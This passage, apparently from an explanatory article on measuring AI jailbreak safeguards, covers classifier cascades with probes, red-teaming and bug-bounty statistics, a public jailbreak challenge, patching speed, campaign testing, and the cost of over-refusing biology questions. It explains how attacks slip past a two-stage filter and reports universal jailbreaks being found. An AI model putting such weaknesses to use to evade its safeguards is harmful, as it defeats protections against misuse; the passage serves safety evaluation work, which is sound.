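| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is impressive, but the gain in security is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single discovery. If the final system were no more secure than the older design, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The red-teamers, questions and rewards also varied between tests.

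Anthropic says refusals fell by 87% from the original system, from the earlier rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the same study, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. Even so, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 at 0.05%, compared with 4.4 million at the early version's 44%.

The final system saves computation by using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. An attack succeeds if either stage misses it, because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier. If the probe missed 1% of attacks and the stronger classifier missed 2% of the rest, about 3% would get through. The developers can reduce this risk by setting the probe to flag traffic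 on weaker evidence, since its false alarms lead to a second check and not to a refusal.

For the requests that reach the second stage, the system combines the scores of both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less computation. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks as in the comparison, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

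### Repairing a safeguard before others reuse the attack

Once somebody has found an attack, the harm depends on how long it keeps working. If people use a new jailbreak 100 times a day, a repair after 30 days allows 3,000 uses, and a repair after one day allows 100. Fast repair limits the harm from a successful attack, but it doesn't change the chance that somebody finds the first one.

In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts on a protected model, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that ended then would have found no complete success. Four participants got through all eight on the last two days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal. Anthropic left the classifiers unrepaired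 throughout and gave people quick automated feedback, both of which made attacks easier than they would be in real use.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, so one month was fast enough.

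That depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help. If someone could use a jailbreak to cause a disaster within days, the developer would probably react too late. Clymer and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

### Attackers with no fixed chance of success

The limit R/k doesn't hold for an attacker who learns, because the chances p₁, p₂ and so on then change from one attempt to the next. Keeping their sum below R is enough, but the later chances are hard to estimate from early attempts.

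Red-teamers in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' third system without finding a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The experts' chance of success was different from the original group's, and more attempts by the original group would not have measured it.

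A developer can avoid estimating p by testing whole campaigns. To support R = 1%, it would need about 300 independent campaigns without a success, each by a capable attacker who adapts over the full budget. At 1,000 attempts each, that is 300,000 attempts, as in the simple calculation. But hiring 300 capable attackers is much harder than running one program 300,000 times. Most developers will have to accept a looser limit or rely on other evidence as well. Thirty campaigns without a success support a limit of only about 10%.

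### Harms too severe to allow even once

R = 0 requires p = 0, which no test can establish, even though accepting any R above zero may seem wrong for a biological weapon. Some risk also exists without AI, so Clymer and colleagues limit the additional expected harm that the AI system causes, which the developer can at least estimate. They admit that their model is simple and its numbers are very uncertain.

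A developer can also make each success less useful. Sharma and colleagues point out that a complex weapon takes many steps, and that their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions. If an attacker needed ten answers, had a 60% chance of getting each, and could not use partial ones, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This simplifies a calculation that Sharma and colleagues present only as an illustration. The simplified version has the same weakness as multiplying layers, because a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker may also find a missing answer in a textbook.

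The surest protection is to withhold the help entirely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

### What strict limits cost other users

Scientists bore much of the burden of this decision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept those on virology and toxicology.

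Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a false refusal. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is hostile, and a stricter setting cuts the success rate of attacks from 2% to 1% but raises false refusals from 0.05% to 0.5%. In 10 million requests, the stricter setting stops one more attack and refuses about 45,000 more harmless requests, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 45,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. An attack that produces a weapon capable of killing thousands of people could easily do that much harm, but one that produces a rude joke is unlikely to. A single limit would be too strict for jokes or too lax for weapons, so developers should set separate limits for different kinds of harm.

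### Limits in hours instead of percentages

Developers can also state a limit as the effort an attack should take. In Clymer and colleagues' method, red-teamers work through a list of harmful requests and record how long they take to get each one answered. Bans would make these tests slow and erratic, so the developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open and adds time for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

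The developer then estimates how many attackers would give up. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers from the model to have a 10% chance of causing the harm, and can use two a day. This takes 30 days with an unprotected model, or 90 if getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. If 40 in 100 such attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5 in 100 for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 10% chance by seven-eighths.

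A system can look much safer when measured by successful attacks per attempt than by the hours an attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues' final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. The whole group spent 1,736 hours for that one success, and with 95% confidence the true average is at least about 370 hours per success. The two measures can also rank systems differently. The second and third systems had almost the same rate of discoveries per attempt, but finding a vulnerability took less time on average in the third.

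A limit in hours is easier to compare with how long real attackers would keep trying, and it doesn't reward a developer whose testers make thousands of pointless attempts. But a published jailbreak can make it obsolete overnight. A rate is better for harms that add up, such as spam, where the developer can measure the traffic and cares about the total.

The photo-sharing site could use both. It might require that its filter misjudge no more than 1 ordinary upload in 10,000, that skilled testers with five accounts need at least 40 hours on average to post a prohibited picture, and that its staff block any new trick within a day of its discovery.
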